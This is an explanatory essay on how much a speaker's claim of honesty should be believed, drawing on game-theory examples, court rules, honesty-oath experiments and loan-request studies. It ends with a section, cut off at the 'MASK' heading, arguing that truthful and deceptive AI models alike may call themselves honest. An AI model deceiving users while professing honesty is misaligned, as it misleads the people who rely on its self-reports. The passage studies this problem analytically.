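In experiments, people are more truthful than these models predict. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational*, describes one by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a receiver a message naming a number, and the receiver then chose a number. The receiver did best by choosing the true number, while the sender wanted the receiver to choose a number 0, 1 or 2 higher, depending on the version of the game. When the gap was 2, the theory predicts that messages will carry no information and that receivers will ignore them and always choose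 3. Senders did exaggerate, but their messages still tended to rise with the true number. Receivers also believed the messages more than they should have, given how much senders exaggerated.

Claims of honesty that are easy to make may therefore have some value, but listeners who know this can still overrate them. One explanation for their value is that many people dislike lying. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, economists have mostly studied two extremes on a continuum, one in which people can lie freely and another in which they can withhold information but can't lie. A guilty conscience falls between these extremes because it discourages lying without preventing it. It probably has the least effect on practised swindlers, whom listeners most want to deter.

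### When exposure is likely enough

Suppose a dishonest dealer gains 100 if a customer believes he is honest, and loses 1,000 if someone later exposes him. If the chance of exposure is 5%, his expected loss is 5% of 1,000, or 50. Since this is less than the 100 he gains, he says he is honest, just as an honest dealer would, and the customer learns nothing from the claim.

If the chance of exposure is 20%, a dishonest dealer's expected loss is 200, so he doesn't make the claim. Honest dealers have nothing to expose, so they still make it. A customer can now believe the claim because only honest dealers make it, even though making it costs them no more than before.

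The threshold in this example is a 10% chance of exposure, at which the dealer expects to lose as much as he gains. His decision depends on what he thinks the chance is. A dealer who wrongly thinks that nobody will check will make the claim even if exposure is almost certain, and a nervous one may keep quiet when he is safe.

In the 5% case, the dealer gains 100 only if customers believe him, and they may start to ignore him once they notice that every dealer claims to be honest. If only 40% of them believed the claim, it would bring him 40 on average, less than the 50 he risks (assuming he runs the same risk whether or not a customer believes him), so he would stop making it. Once dealers like him stopped, the claim would usually be true, and customers would have reason to believe it again.

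Behaviour can also settle at a point where only some dishonest dealers make the claim. Suppose that half of all dealers are honest and that customers buy only if they are at least 75% confident in a dealer's honesty. If every honest dealer and one in three dishonest dealers make the claim, exactly 75% of those who make it are honest, so customers don't mind whether they buy. If half of the customers buy, a dishonest dealer's average gain from the claim is 50, which equals his expected loss from exposure, so he doesn't mind whether he makes it. The likelihood ratio is then 3. A small risk of exposure can therefore make a claim moderately good evidence, as long as customers are sceptical enough to keep the gain from lying low.

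### Punishing honest speakers by mistake

The example assumed that only liars pay the penalty. In practice an honest dealer may also lose 1,000, for instance because a customer takes an honest mistake for a lie. If this happens to 2% of the honest dealers who make the claim, each has an expected loss of 20, so the claim is still worth making for a gain of 100. If it happens to 12%, the expected loss is 120, so honest dealers keep quiet too and nobody makes the claim.

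For the claim to separate the two groups, liars must face a chance of punishment above 10% and honest dealers a chance below 10%. A heavier penalty can make up for a low chance of catching liars, but only if investigators can tell liars from honest dealers. If the penalty is 3,000, the dividing line falls to about 3.3%, and a 5% chance of exposure is enough to deter a liar. But the same penalty would also deter honest dealers who face a 4% chance of wrongful punishment.

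Some honest people pay the penalty even when the arrangement works. If 1,000 honest dealers make the claim and 2% of them are unlucky, 20 dealers lose 1,000 each. If the penalty has deterred every liar, those 20 are the only people punished. Anyone who realised this would want to stop punishing dealers, but then the liars would return.

The risk of wrongful punishment also makes silence harder to interpret. An honest dealer who would gain only 10 by making the claim has no reason to accept an expected loss of 20, so customers who assume that a silent dealer is dishonest would be wrong about him.

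### Warranties

A warranty costs a dealer more on a bad car than on a good one. Suppose a gearbox repair costs 2,000, and the chance of needing one within a year is 5% for a car with a sound gearbox and 60% for a car with a failing one. A one-year warranty then costs the dealer an average of 100 on the sound car and 1,200 on the failing one. If buyers will pay 500 more for a car with a warranty, the dealer profits by offering it on sound cars and loses money by offering it on failing ones. A buyer can therefore treat the offer as some evidence that the gearbox is sound, even without knowing whether the dealer is honest.

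A warranty on a car makes the dealer pay for a faulty gearbox whether he lied about it or made an honest mistake, so it gives him a reason to be accurate as well as honest. His claim to be honest would not protect the buyer from his mistakes.

A warranty's value depends on how likely the dealer is to pay claims. A dealer who plans to close his business next month can offer a ten-year warranty on anything. Other dealers can write exclusions that remove most of the cost, and a buyer who doesn't read them may be reassured by a promise that costs the dealer almost nothing.

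### Sworn testimony and character witnesses

A witness who knowingly lies under oath commits perjury, and a court can send her to prison for it. An honest mistake is not perjury, so the threat gives her a reason to be honest but much less reason to be accurate. Courts expect every witness to take an oath or make an equivalent affirmation, so her agreeing to do so is almost no evidence about her, though it can still affect what she says afterwards.

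How much the threat of a perjury charge deters lying depends on what the witness stands to gain and lose by it. A passer-by with no interest in the case gains little by lying, so even a small chance of prison should deter her. A defendant who will get ten years if the jury disbelieves him might well accept a small chance of getting two more for perjury.

American federal courts limit when others can vouch for a witness's honesty. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 608(a), quoted in the Eleventh Circuit's *Annotations and Comments*, a party can attack or support a witness's credibility with testimony about her reputation for truthfulness or with someone's opinion of how truthful she is. But the party may present evidence that she is truthful only after someone has attacked her character for truthfulness.

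The committee that drafted the rule followed the older common-law practice. It justified the limit by the "enormous needless consumption of time" that the opposite practice would involve, according to its note, reprinted in Crushendo's *Federal Rules of Evidence*. Nearly every witness could find a friend or employer to call her truthful. If the rule allowed it, lawyers would call such people for every witness, and the jury would hear much praise that hardly distinguished the witnesses.

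An attack on a witness's character gives the jury a specific question to decide. Evidence that she is known as a liar, or has a conviction that bears on her honesty, counts as such an attack, but evidence that she is biased does not. If a lawyer shows that the witness is the defendant's sister, he has given the jury a reason to think she might lie in this case, but not that she is generally a liar, so her friends aren't allowed to testify to her good character.

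Reid ridiculed asking a man about his own honesty once someone had called it into question. Rule 608(a) allows support for a witness's honesty at that point, but the support comes from other people, who can lose something by giving it. The opposing lawyer may test a character witness by asking about specific times the person she is praising was dishonest. A witness with many lies in his past therefore takes a risk if he brings in a friend to vouch for him.

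### Building a reputation and spending it

Most people who say they are honest offer no warranty and face no prosecution if they lie, but they can lose other people's trust. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a person who has to decide whether to trust someone whose motives she doesn't know. In the model, a source can communicate its reliability only through actions, so it becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and claiming to be reliable has no effect.

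The source may be a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains when the listener is misled. In Crawford's summary, the enemy also tells the truth until a sufficiently important opportunity to lie comes along, and then uses his reputation to deceive. Suppose a financial adviser earns 10,000 a year from a client who trusts him, and he expects to keep her for another five years. If she caught him lying, he would lose about 50,000. He has good reason to tell her the truth about an investment that would pay him a 2,000 commission, but not about one that would pay him 80,000.

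A long record of honesty can therefore prove little. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) works through an example in which a board fills a one-year post five times in a row. Each year it can choose a dull but safe candidate, who is worth 0.5 to it, or an able one, who is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board wants and 0 if he follows the opposite policy. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the able candidate shares its aims. Otherwise he is an opportunist who prefers the opposite policy.

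If there were only one year, the board would choose the safe candidate. Over five years, it chooses the able one at first, because even an opportunist has a reason to behave well. An opportunist gets 2 for each year in the post if he does what the board wants, 3 if he does what he likes, and 1 for each year out of it. If he did what he liked in the first year, the board would never choose him again, and he would get 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7. If he waits, he can expect 10. In the equilibrium that Salonen and Wiberg describe, he behaves well for the first three years, has a 50% chance of behaving well in the fourth, and does what he likes in the fifth.

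After the three perfect years, the board should still think there is only a one-in-three chance that he shares its aims, because an opportunist would have behaved the same way. A fourth good year raises the chance to one in two. But in the meantime the board has received 1 each year instead of 0.5, because his reputation made him reliable as long as he had something to gain from keeping it.

The remark "I have never lied to you" may be true even if the speaker has been waiting for a matter large enough to lie about. A listener should compare what he would gain by lying now with what he could have gained before, and consider how much longer he will need her trust. A long record of telling the truth about small matters is weaker evidence when the current matter is large or the speaker is about to retire.

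### When reputation makes honest people lie

Concern for reputation can also make honest people less truthful. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants but worries about looking biased. One of his examples is a financial adviser whose client suspects her of trying to get rid of surplus stock. A biased adviser would always recommend buying, so an honest adviser who recommends buying because she thinks the asset is good looks more like a biased one.

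Suppose the client is 80% confident that his adviser is honest, that an honest adviser's judgement is right 90% of the time, and that he starts with no opinion about the asset. If she advises against it and he takes her advice to be sincere, he should be 90% confident that it is bad, since a biased adviser would never advise against it. If she recommends it, he should be only 77% confident that it is good. He will also trust her less next time, even if the asset does well, as Morris shows.

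An adviser who expects to give a lot of important advice in the future has a reason to recommend against a good asset now, so that her client will listen to her later. If she cares enough about being listened to later, her advice carries no information. So raising the reputational stakes doesn't always make a source more informative. It works best when lying damages the speaker's reputation but telling an unwelcome truth doesn't.

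### Experiments with honesty oaths

Officials and employers often ask people to promise to be honest before they fill in a form or take up a post. The promise usually adds no new penalty, but it may make lying feel worse. Jacquemet and colleagues (2019), in *Truth Telling Under Oath*, tested this by inviting some participants to sign a solemn oath to tell the truth and then giving them chances to lie. They used four sets of payments, which made lying more or less profitable, and described the task either neutrally or with a reminder that a lie is a lie. The oath halved the number of falsehoods when the description included the reminder, and had a weaker effect when it was neutral. Under both descriptions, people took longer to decide whether to lie after they had signed.

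The wording of an oath seems to matter a good deal. *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content* (Zickfeld and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*) compared 21 oaths that 44 researchers had helped to propose and select. In a game where 21,506 people in Britain and the United States could make money by evading tax, ten of the oaths significantly improved compliance compared with no oath, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The best oath nearly halved evasion. Neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which oaths would work best.

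*Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (Shu and colleagues, 2012) reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top rather than at the bottom. Government agencies adopted the idea. The same researchers later joined Kristal and colleagues (2020) in *Signing at the Beginning versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty*, which found no effect in five experiments with 4,559 participants or in a direct repetition of one of the original experiments with 1,235. In 2021 other researchers published evidence that someone had fabricated the data in the original study's field experiment with a car insurer, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper. These results concern only the position of the signature, so they don't show that signing a promise is useless.

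The successful experiments show that an oath can make people more honest, but not that people who agree to take one were more honest to begin with. Experimenters usually choose at random which group is offered the oath, so that both groups contain about the same share of honest people. Any difference between the groups then comes from the oath.

A listener can benefit from either effect, but she learns something different from each. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 60 would tell the truth about their income and 40 would lie.

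- If all 100 take an oath and it persuades half of the liars to tell the truth, 80 of them tell the truth. A listener should be 80% confident in what any of them says about their income, although their agreeing to swear has revealed nothing about who was honest before.
- If the oath changes nobody's behaviour but half of the liars refuse to take it, 80 people swear and 60 of them tell the truth. A listener should be 75% confident in someone who swears and should disbelieve anyone who refuses.

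If liars refuse to swear an oath, a person's willingness to swear is also a reason to trust her other statements. If the oath instead makes people more honest, it gives a listener no reason to trust what they say about anything it doesn't cover, and its effect may wear off. An employer who reads that oaths reduce lying and so hires the applicant most eager to swear that he is honest has mistaken the second effect for the first.

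### Confidence as a stake

A speaker can also put his reputation at risk by saying how sure he is. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments in which people judged witnesses who had made a mistake in their testimony. The mistake damaged a witness's general credibility more if he had been confident about it than if he had been unsure. Confident witnesses usually seem more credible when nobody has caught them in a mistake, but after the error the less confident witness could seem more credible.

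This roughly follows Bayes' rule. Suppose a juror thinks a witness is equally likely to be calibrated or to be a bluffer, who is right 60% of the time however sure he sounds. If the witness says he is "99% sure" and turns out to be wrong, the juror's confidence that he is calibrated should fall from 50% to about 2%, because a calibrated witness would make that mistake 1% of the time and a bluffer 40% of the time. If he had said he was 60% sure, both kinds of witness would have been equally likely to be wrong, so her confidence shouldn't change.

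If the 99% claim had been right, her confidence that he was calibrated would have risen only to 62%. So a witness who overstates his confidence gains a little trust each time he is right and can lose nearly all of it when he is wrong. A calibrated witness rarely loses trust this way. Stated confidence therefore works like the dealer's claim of honesty when exposure is likely, because a bluffer risks more by making it than someone who knows the subject does.

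Later experiments supported the idea that listeners care about calibration. In *The Benefits of Knowing What You Know (and What You Don't)*, Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) had participants choose between two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. Whom participants believed depended on how well each witness's confidence had matched their accuracy, not on confidence or accuracy alone. Tenney and colleagues found in 2011 that five- and six-year-olds paid attention to confidence and to accuracy but not to the match between them. Adults became worse at using calibration when they had to do another task at the same time, which suggests that using it takes some effort.

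None of this deters a bluffer if nobody finds out that he was wrong. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, found that participants gave confident but inaccurate advisers low credibility ratings when they could see how accurate the advisers had been. When that information was missing or cost money, confident advisers were more persuasive whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser was, the less interested participants were in buying his record, so a bluffer's confidence can make people less likely to check whether he has been right.

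The man at the bus stop risks little by saying he is honest. If his directions are wrong, the traveller will stop believing him, but she doesn't know his name and will probably never see him again. He would risk far more by saying the same thing to a neighbour.

How a speaker expresses confidence also matters. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), participants judged potential advisers and colleagues before and after learning how well those people had performed. Overconfident people made a better impression at first. Once participants knew the results, they thought less of people who had put their overconfidence into words than of people who had been cautious. But they still preferred people who had shown overconfidence only through their manner to the cautious ones. Others can hold a speaker to the words "I am certain", but he can deny having claimed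 anything if he only looked certain.

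## Whether people who profess honesty are more honest

Researchers have compared how often honest and dishonest sources say they are honest in company reports, loan requests, questionnaires and job applications, but nobody has done so for strangers at bus stops. Some studies found that honest sources say it more often, and others found that dishonest sources do.

### Why a claim of honesty can sound suspicious

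Many people grow wary of a salesman who keeps telling them how honest he is, and there is a good argument for this. Speakers don't usually mention what they expect a listener to take for granted. A man at a bus stop doesn't tell a traveller that he can see or that he understands English. If he tells her that he is truthful, he seems to expect her to doubt it, and he may know of a reason why she should.

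If people claim to be honest when they expect doubt, the claim is evidence of dishonesty only if dishonest people expect doubt more often than honest people do, or gain more by removing it. Both seem likely of swindlers. A swindler knows he is deceiving his customers and makes his living only if they don't notice, while an honest shopkeeper may never have wondered whether strangers believe her.

Suppose 60% of honest sellers and 90% of dishonest ones volunteer that they are honest. The likelihood ratio is 2/3, so a customer's confidence in a seller's honesty should drop from 80% to about 73% when he makes the claim. If he doesn't make it, her confidence should rise to about 94%, because honest sellers are four times as likely to keep quiet. A seller who makes the claim is still probably honest. If 80 of 100 sellers are honest, 48 honest ones and 18 dishonest ones will make it.

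Honest people can also have reasons to expect doubt. An honest used-car dealer knows that people distrust used-car dealers, and a former prisoner who intends to obey the law knows that employers will doubt him. So a volunteered claim of honesty is mainly a sign that the speaker expects doubt. How strongly it also suggests dishonesty depends on whether honest people in the same position would expect doubt too.

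### Ethics in company reports

Companies listed in the United States file an annual report called a 10-K, in which managers have some freedom in how they describe the company. Loughran, McDonald and Yun (2009), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, searched the reports for 1994 to 2006 for ethics-related terms. Companies that used these terms were more likely to face class action lawsuits, to score poorly on measures of corporate governance, and to be "sin stocks", such as tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies. The researchers concluded that managers who present their companies as ethical are more likely to be misleading the public.

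All three measures are indirect, however. A brewer can be honest, and a lawsuit is only an accusation. A company in legal trouble also has a reason to write about ethics whether or not it did anything wrong, so the trouble may have prompted the ethics language. In addition, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed during the study period, made companies disclose whether they had a code of ethics for senior financial officers, so some later reports mention ethics because the law requires it. Loughran and colleagues therefore also examined the reports from before the Act separately.

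Even a real difference might not help an investor much. If shareholders sued 6% of the companies that wrote about ethics and 4% of the others, 94% of the companies that wrote about ethics would still have faced no such lawsuit.

Loughran and McDonald later joined the business ethicist James Otteson in a study of companies' published codes of ethics. According to the University of Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business, they examined 350 large American firms from the S&P 500. This time the words were a good sign, since firms whose codes contained more language about trust and moral behaviour were more likely to appear on the Ethisphere Institute's list of the most ethical companies.

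The results may differ because regulators and stock exchanges expect a listed company to have a code, so moral language in one doesn't suggest that the company is responding to doubts about its conduct. But the two studies also measured ethical conduct differently. If a well-written code impresses the people who draw up the list, the later result partly reflects their response to moral language rather than how the companies behave.

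### Loan requests that mention God

Prosper, an American website where people lend money to strangers, provides a better test because it records whether borrowers repaid. At the time of the studies, borrowers stated how much they wanted and the highest interest rate they would pay. The site gave each borrower a credit grade, and borrowers could write anything they liked in a text box. Lenders then decided whether to bid.

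In *When Words Sweat*, Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein (2019) analysed 122,479 loan requests from April 2007 to October 2008. Lenders funded 19,446 of them, and about a third of those borrowers defaulted. Requests from borrowers who defaulted were twice as likely to contain the word "god" as requests from those who repaid. Pleas for help, explanations and accounts of hardship were also more common among defaulters. Borrowers who repaid were more likely to use financial terms, and their requests were 4.8 times as likely to contain "reinvest".

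If a lender thought a borrower had a 65% chance of repaying and knew nothing else about him, a mention of God in the loan request would have been a reason to lower that estimate to about 48%. Lenders tended to avoid requests containing words that defaulters used, but they seem to have missed this sign. Netzer and colleagues list "god" and "god bless" among the exceptions, which were more strongly associated with default than with rejection.

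Press accounts of the research often mention promises too. The Week's *How to tell if someone will repay their loan* lists "promise," "will pay" and "God" among the expressions used by the borrowers least likely to repay. Quartz's *The words people use when asking to borrow money*, which covers an earlier version of the research, reports that Netzer told a conference that politeness and the future tense tend to go with promises people don't intend to keep.

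The main text of the published article gives no separate figure for "promise". The word appears in an invented loan request whose writer also mentions his wife and sons, asks for help, blesses the lender and says he works hard. The researchers estimate that he is about eight times as likely to default as the writer of a plainer request who says he pays his bills on time. The estimate compares the two whole requests, so it doesn't show how much the promise contributes.

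Given one repaid loan and one defaulted loan, a computer model that used only financial and demographic facts could pick out the repaid one about 71% of the time. A model that used only the text was right 67% of the time, and one that used both was right 73% of the time. So the text was quite informative, but most of its information overlapped with what a lender could already see. The researchers estimated that adding the text would still have earned about $57,600 more on a million dollars of loans.

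None of this directly measures honesty. Many of these loans fell due during a severe recession, and someone who loses his job may default on a loan he sincerely meant to repay. Netzer and colleagues suggest that the defaulters' writing may have reflected doubts about whether they could pay, and don't claim that the defaulters meant to deceive anyone. "God bless you" isn't a claim of honesty, and it may be more common among people who are short of money.

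The pattern could also disappear once people know about it. UDaily's *Words to borrow*, a University of Delaware article about the research, suggests that applicants may want to avoid the words that defaulters use. Netzer and colleagues respond to this kind of worry by arguing that people can't easily control their pronouns and tenses. But anyone can delete "I promise", and a language model can rewrite the whole request. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* rewrites old Prosper descriptions with ChatGPT to estimate how lending would change if borrowers had such help.

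### Borrowers who call themselves honest

An earlier study of the same website comes closer to the question. *Tell Me a Good Story and I May Lend You Money* (Herzenstein, Sonenshein and Dholakia, 2011) reported the outcomes of 1,493 loan requests from June 2006 and June 2007. Pairs of research assistants read each request and noted whether the borrower claimed to be trustworthy, successful, hardworking, religious, in economic hardship, or moral, which included any claim to be honest. One borrower in the moral group admitted that he looked like a terrible risk on paper but called himself "an honest, decent person".

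About 62% of borrowers presented themselves as trustworthy. They attracted bids worth 121% of the amount they wanted, on average, compared with 82% for the others. About 15% of borrowers called themselves honest or moral, which made no detectable difference to lenders.

Two years later, 21% of the 728 funded loans were in default. Herzenstein and colleagues compared the borrowers after allowing for credit grade, the terms of the loan and personal details such as sex and marital status:

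- Those who called themselves trustworthy were more likely to have paid early than on schedule, but the claim did not separate borrowers who paid from borrowers who defaulted.
- Those who called themselves honest or moral had about twice the odds of being up to date rather than in default.

Lenders therefore rewarded the less useful claim and ignored the more useful one. If 10% of defaulters called themselves honest or moral, doubled odds would mean that about 19% of borrowers who were up to date did so, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. This counts against the view that claims of honesty are always a warning sign, since these borrowers made them unprompted to people they wanted money from.

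The evidence is fairly weak. The researchers did not firmly predict which claims would matter, and they compared six kinds of claim with several repayment outcomes, so a few apparent effects could easily be due to chance. Probably only a hundred or so of the funded borrowers called themselves honest or moral. A larger study that separated "I am honest" from other moral claims would be much more informative.

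Another result gives some reason to be suspicious of such claims. Borrowers who made more of the six kinds of claim tended to default more often, from 12% of those who made none to 29% of those who made four or more. After the researchers allowed for credit grades and other differences, however, the pattern fell just short of statistical significance.

### Claims by people with something to explain

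Borrowers with bad credit made more claims about themselves, averaging about 1.7 in the riskiest credit grade and between 1.4 and 1.5 in the safest. This fits the idea that people vouch for themselves when they expect to be doubted. It also means that a claim can be a bad sign among borrowers in general but a good sign among those with similar records.

An invented example shows how. There are 1,000 borrowers with good credit and 1,000 with poor credit:

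- With good credit, 900 repay and 100 default. Ninety of those who repay call themselves honest, and so do five of those who default.
- With poor credit, 500 repay and 500 default. Two hundred of those who repay call themselves honest, and so do 150 of those who default.

In total, 290 of the 1,400 borrowers who repay call themselves honest (21%), compared with 155 of the 600 who default (26%). The likelihood ratio is 0.8, so a lender who can't see anyone's credit record should trust a borrower slightly less for calling himself honest. But a lender who can see the records should trust him more, because the ratio is 2 among borrowers with good credit and 1.33 among those with poor credit.

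The difference arises because the claim is partly a sign of poor credit. A lender who already knows that a borrower has poor credit shouldn't count it against him again. Likewise, an employer who knows about an applicant's conviction shouldn't penalize him for insisting he is honest now, since almost anyone in his position would.

This may be why some claims look worse in everyday life than they did in the 2011 study, but it can't explain all the findings. In some analyses, Netzer and colleagues controlled for credit grades and other financial facts, and found broadly similar words associated with default. Both studies include requests from June 2007, so they are not independent tests.

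### From a correlation to a likelihood ratio

Psychologists usually study honesty by giving people a questionnaire and then watching what they do. They report the result as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when questionnaire scores don't rise or fall with behaviour. A listener who wants to use the result has to convert it into a likelihood ratio.

If half of people are honest and half claim to be, a correlation of 0.3 between being honest and claiming to be means that about 65% of honest people make the claim and about 35% of dishonest people do. The likelihood ratio is 65/35, or about 1.9, so a listener who was 50% confident that someone was honest should move to 65% after hearing the claim. A correlation of 0.15 gives a ratio of about 1.4.

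Most people say they are honest, so real splits are seldom even. If 90% of people are honest and 90% claim to be, the same correlation of 0.3 means that 93% of honest people and 63% of dishonest people make the claim, a ratio of about 1.5. The correlation is mostly due to the people who don't make the claim, so a listener who was already 90% confident in someone's honesty should become 93% confident after hearing the claim, but should drop to 63% if the person declines to make it.

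### People who admit to lying

Halevy, Shalvi and Verschuere, in *Being honest about dishonesty*, asked people how often they lied and compared the answers with their behavior. Most reported little or no lying. Those who said they lied frequently also cheated more and scored higher for psychopathic tendencies. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Many liars prove honest about their dishonesty* (2013), the researchers think these traits may explain the frankness, because manipulative, insensitive people have little trouble admitting their lies.

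The cheating measure was a dice test. In such tests, people typically roll a die in private and report the number, and they are paid more for some numbers than others. The privacy encourages people to behave as they normally would, but it also keeps researchers from being sure who lied. If 30 people out of 120 would report a six whatever they rolled, about 45 people will report one, and about 15 of those will be honest people who rolled a six. Misclassifying people in this way usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is.

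Another experiment, *Self-reported ethical risk taking tendencies predict actual dishonesty*, considered whether people are dishonest about their dishonesty, in which case their answers would be unrelated to their behaviour. Participants predicted coin tosses and then reported how many they had got right. They had also rated their willingness to take various risks, including unethical ones. People who said they were more willing to take unethical risks reported more correct predictions, but only when correct predictions earned them money. This makes it less likely that they were just careless with the form or liked to look lucky, since the pattern should then have appeared without the money too.

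Both studies suggest that self-reports contain some truth, but much of it may come from the minority who admit to bad behaviour, since admissions tend to be more credible than boasts. The large group who told Halevy and colleagues that they rarely lied presumably included both honest people and liars who wouldn't admit it. A correlation across all participants doesn't show how many of each there were.

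### Integrity tests

Some employers give job applicants an integrity test. One type includes open questions about theft and dishonesty, such as whether the applicant has ever taken goods from an employer or thinks that most people steal. Another type covers related traits, such as dependability and self-control. Applicants who want the job have an incentive to give flattering answers, which is a reason to doubt that the tests work.

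Deniz Ones, Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Frank Schmidt concluded in 1993 that integrity tests worked well. They combined 665 correlations, based on 576,460 data points, and estimated that test scores had a correlation of 0.41 with supervisors' ratings of job performance. The tests also predicted disruptive behaviour such as theft, absenteeism and disciplinary problems. But much of the evidence came from the companies that sold the tests, and many of their studies were unpublished.

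Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues reviewed the research on integrity tests again in 2012, with stricter rules about which studies to include. From 104 studies, they estimated that test scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with job performance. The correlation was 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in studies by other researchers. The overall correlation with misconduct at work was higher, at 0.32.

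Publishers have a commercial interest in good results, so the gap is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove distortion, since publishers may also have better access to large groups of real applicants. Ones and her colleagues disputed the new analysis, including its choice of studies. Tests also look weaker than they are when employers reject everyone with a low score, because the employers never find out how those people would have behaved. The 1993 figure of 0.41 is adjusted for this and the 2012 figure of 0.15 is not. Van Iddekinge and colleagues had little information for this adjustment, but when they tried it, their figure rose only to 0.18.

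The correlation between test scores and misconduct varied with how researchers learned of the misconduct. It was 0.42 when employees reported their own, 0.15 when researchers used employers' records, and 0.11 when they asked other people. If scores and misconduct are each split evenly into high and low groups, these correlations correspond to likelihood ratios of about 2.4, 1.4 and 1.2.

The higher figure may be too high, because someone who flatters himself on the test is likely to do so again when he reports his own misconduct. That would produce a correlation even if neither account were true. The lower figures may be too low, because employers don't catch most thieves and colleagues don't see all misconduct. The true value probably lies between them, which would make a good score on an integrity test modest evidence that the applicant is honest.

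### Honesty-Humility

Psychologists who use the HEXACO model of personality describe people by six broad traits, including Honesty-Humility. People with high scores on this trait tend to be sincere, fair and modest, and to care little about wealth and status. The questionnaire covers particular temptations rather than simply whether people are honest. For example, people report whether they would steal a large sum if they were sure of getting away with it, or flatter someone to get a favour.

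Daniel Heck and colleagues (2018), in *Who Lies?*, reanalysed 16 studies in which 5,002 people had a single chance to cheat for money. They used a statistical method that accounts for honest people who win by luck. Each standard deviation increase in Honesty-Humility score went with roughly half the odds of cheating (odds ratio 0.53). If someone with an average score has a 50% chance of cheating, someone one standard deviation above average, who scores higher than about 84% of people, has about a 35% chance, and someone one standard deviation below average has about a 65% chance.

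This is the best evidence that dishonest people describe themselves differently from honest people. The sample is large, the outcome measured is behaviour, and the effect remained after controlling for age, sex and other personality traits. Its main weakness as a guide to salesmen is that the participants gained nothing by looking honest on the questionnaire. The sums at stake in such experiments are also usually small, and someone who wouldn't cheat for a few euros might still do so for a fortune.

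### Volunteered and requested claims

The findings are easier to compare side by side:

| Claim | Did someone ask for it? | Could the speaker gain by it? | Link with honest or reliable behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics terms in annual reports (Loughran and colleagues) | Mostly not | Yes, from investors | Negative |
| Mentions of God in loan requests (Netzer and colleagues) | No | Yes, from lenders | Negative |
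| "Honest" or "moral" in loan requests (Herzenstein and colleagues) | No | Yes, from lenders | Positive |
| Integrity tests (Van Iddekinge and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, a job | Positive, often weak |
| Reports of one's own lying (Halevy and colleagues) | Yes | Little | Positive |
| Honesty-Humility (Heck and colleagues) | Yes | Little | Positive |

All the requested claims in the table are at least weakly good signs. The argument for suspicion predicts that they won't be bad signs, because answering a question that a researcher puts to everybody doesn't show that a person expects doubt. The question makes both honest people and liars think about honesty, so they differ only in their answers, and the claim is a good sign if liars make it even slightly less often than honest people do.

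Volunteering a claim of honesty can also count against the speaker because it shows that they chose to raise the subject. The annual reports and the mentions of God fit this explanation, but the borrowers who called themselves honest don't. They volunteered the claim and wanted money, yet they still seem to have repaid more often than similar borrowers who didn't make it. A plausible explanation is that lenders already knew their credit grades, so the claim no longer revealed that they had something to explain, but the study wasn't designed to test this.

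Whether the speaker has something to gain may matter just as much. People answering a researcher's questionnaire have little reason to lie, while job applicants and borrowers have a strong one. The weak results for integrity tests in employers' records might be due to this incentive, or only to the poor quality of the records. A proper comparison would give the same questionnaire to applicants and to anonymous volunteers and check both groups' behaviour in the same way.

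Claims about specific acts also seem to be better evidence than general ones. The Honesty-Humility questionnaire asks about particular temptations. On Prosper, "never miss", as in never missing a payment, was more common in the loan requests of borrowers who repaid. A specific claim is easier to check, so it is riskier to make falsely, and even an honest person may find it easier to say whether he has missed a payment than whether he is honest. The borrowers who called themselves honest or moral are again an exception, because their claims were very general.

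These conditions are hard to separate because they mostly occur together. The requested claims were usually specific and came from speakers who often had little to gain, while the volunteered claims were usually vague and came from speakers who wanted money. The studies also measured different outcomes, from lawsuits to dice rolls. With so few studies, almost any of these differences could explain the results.

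The man at the bus stop volunteered a general claim of honesty to a stranger and wanted nothing from her, so he doesn't match any row of the table. If the traveller uses the two loan figures as rough limits, the likelihood ratio of his remark is between 0.5 and 1.9. If she was 90% confident that he was honest before the remark, she should be between 82% and 94% confident after it, and she would follow his directions either way.

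A direct experiment could narrow the range. Researchers could recruit several hundred sellers, ask a random half whether they are honest, and record which of the others say so without prompting. They could then send in buyers who already know the goods' defects and count how many sellers in each group disclose them. None of the studies in the table ran this experiment.

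## What AI models say about their own honesty

Researchers can test an AI model's claims about itself more easily than a stranger's. They can ask one model the same question hundreds of times, pressure it to lie, and then ask about its honesty in a new conversation where it has no memory of the test. Most of this work studies large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text.

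### Why a model says it is honest

A chatbot that says it always tries to tell the truth could have learned to say so from either of two kinds of training. Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text, which now includes many descriptions of AI assistants and how they talk. They then reward the model for answers that people prefer, and most people would rather hear an assistant say that it is honest than that it isn't.

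Neither kind of training checks whether a model's reply is true of that model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) argue in *Strangers to Themselves* that nothing in this training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. If so, truthful and deceptive models will both say they are honest, and the claim will have a likelihood ratio of 1.

An AI model that calls itself honest may only be imitating what assistants usually say. The claim is therefore less suspicious than it would be from a salesman, who might say it because he is a swindler and expects to be doubted. It gives users no reason to trust the model less than before.

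A model's claim to be honest could be informative if the training that teaches it to call itself honest also makes it behave more honestly. To find out whether it does, researchers have to measure the model's honesty without relying on what it says about itself.

### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

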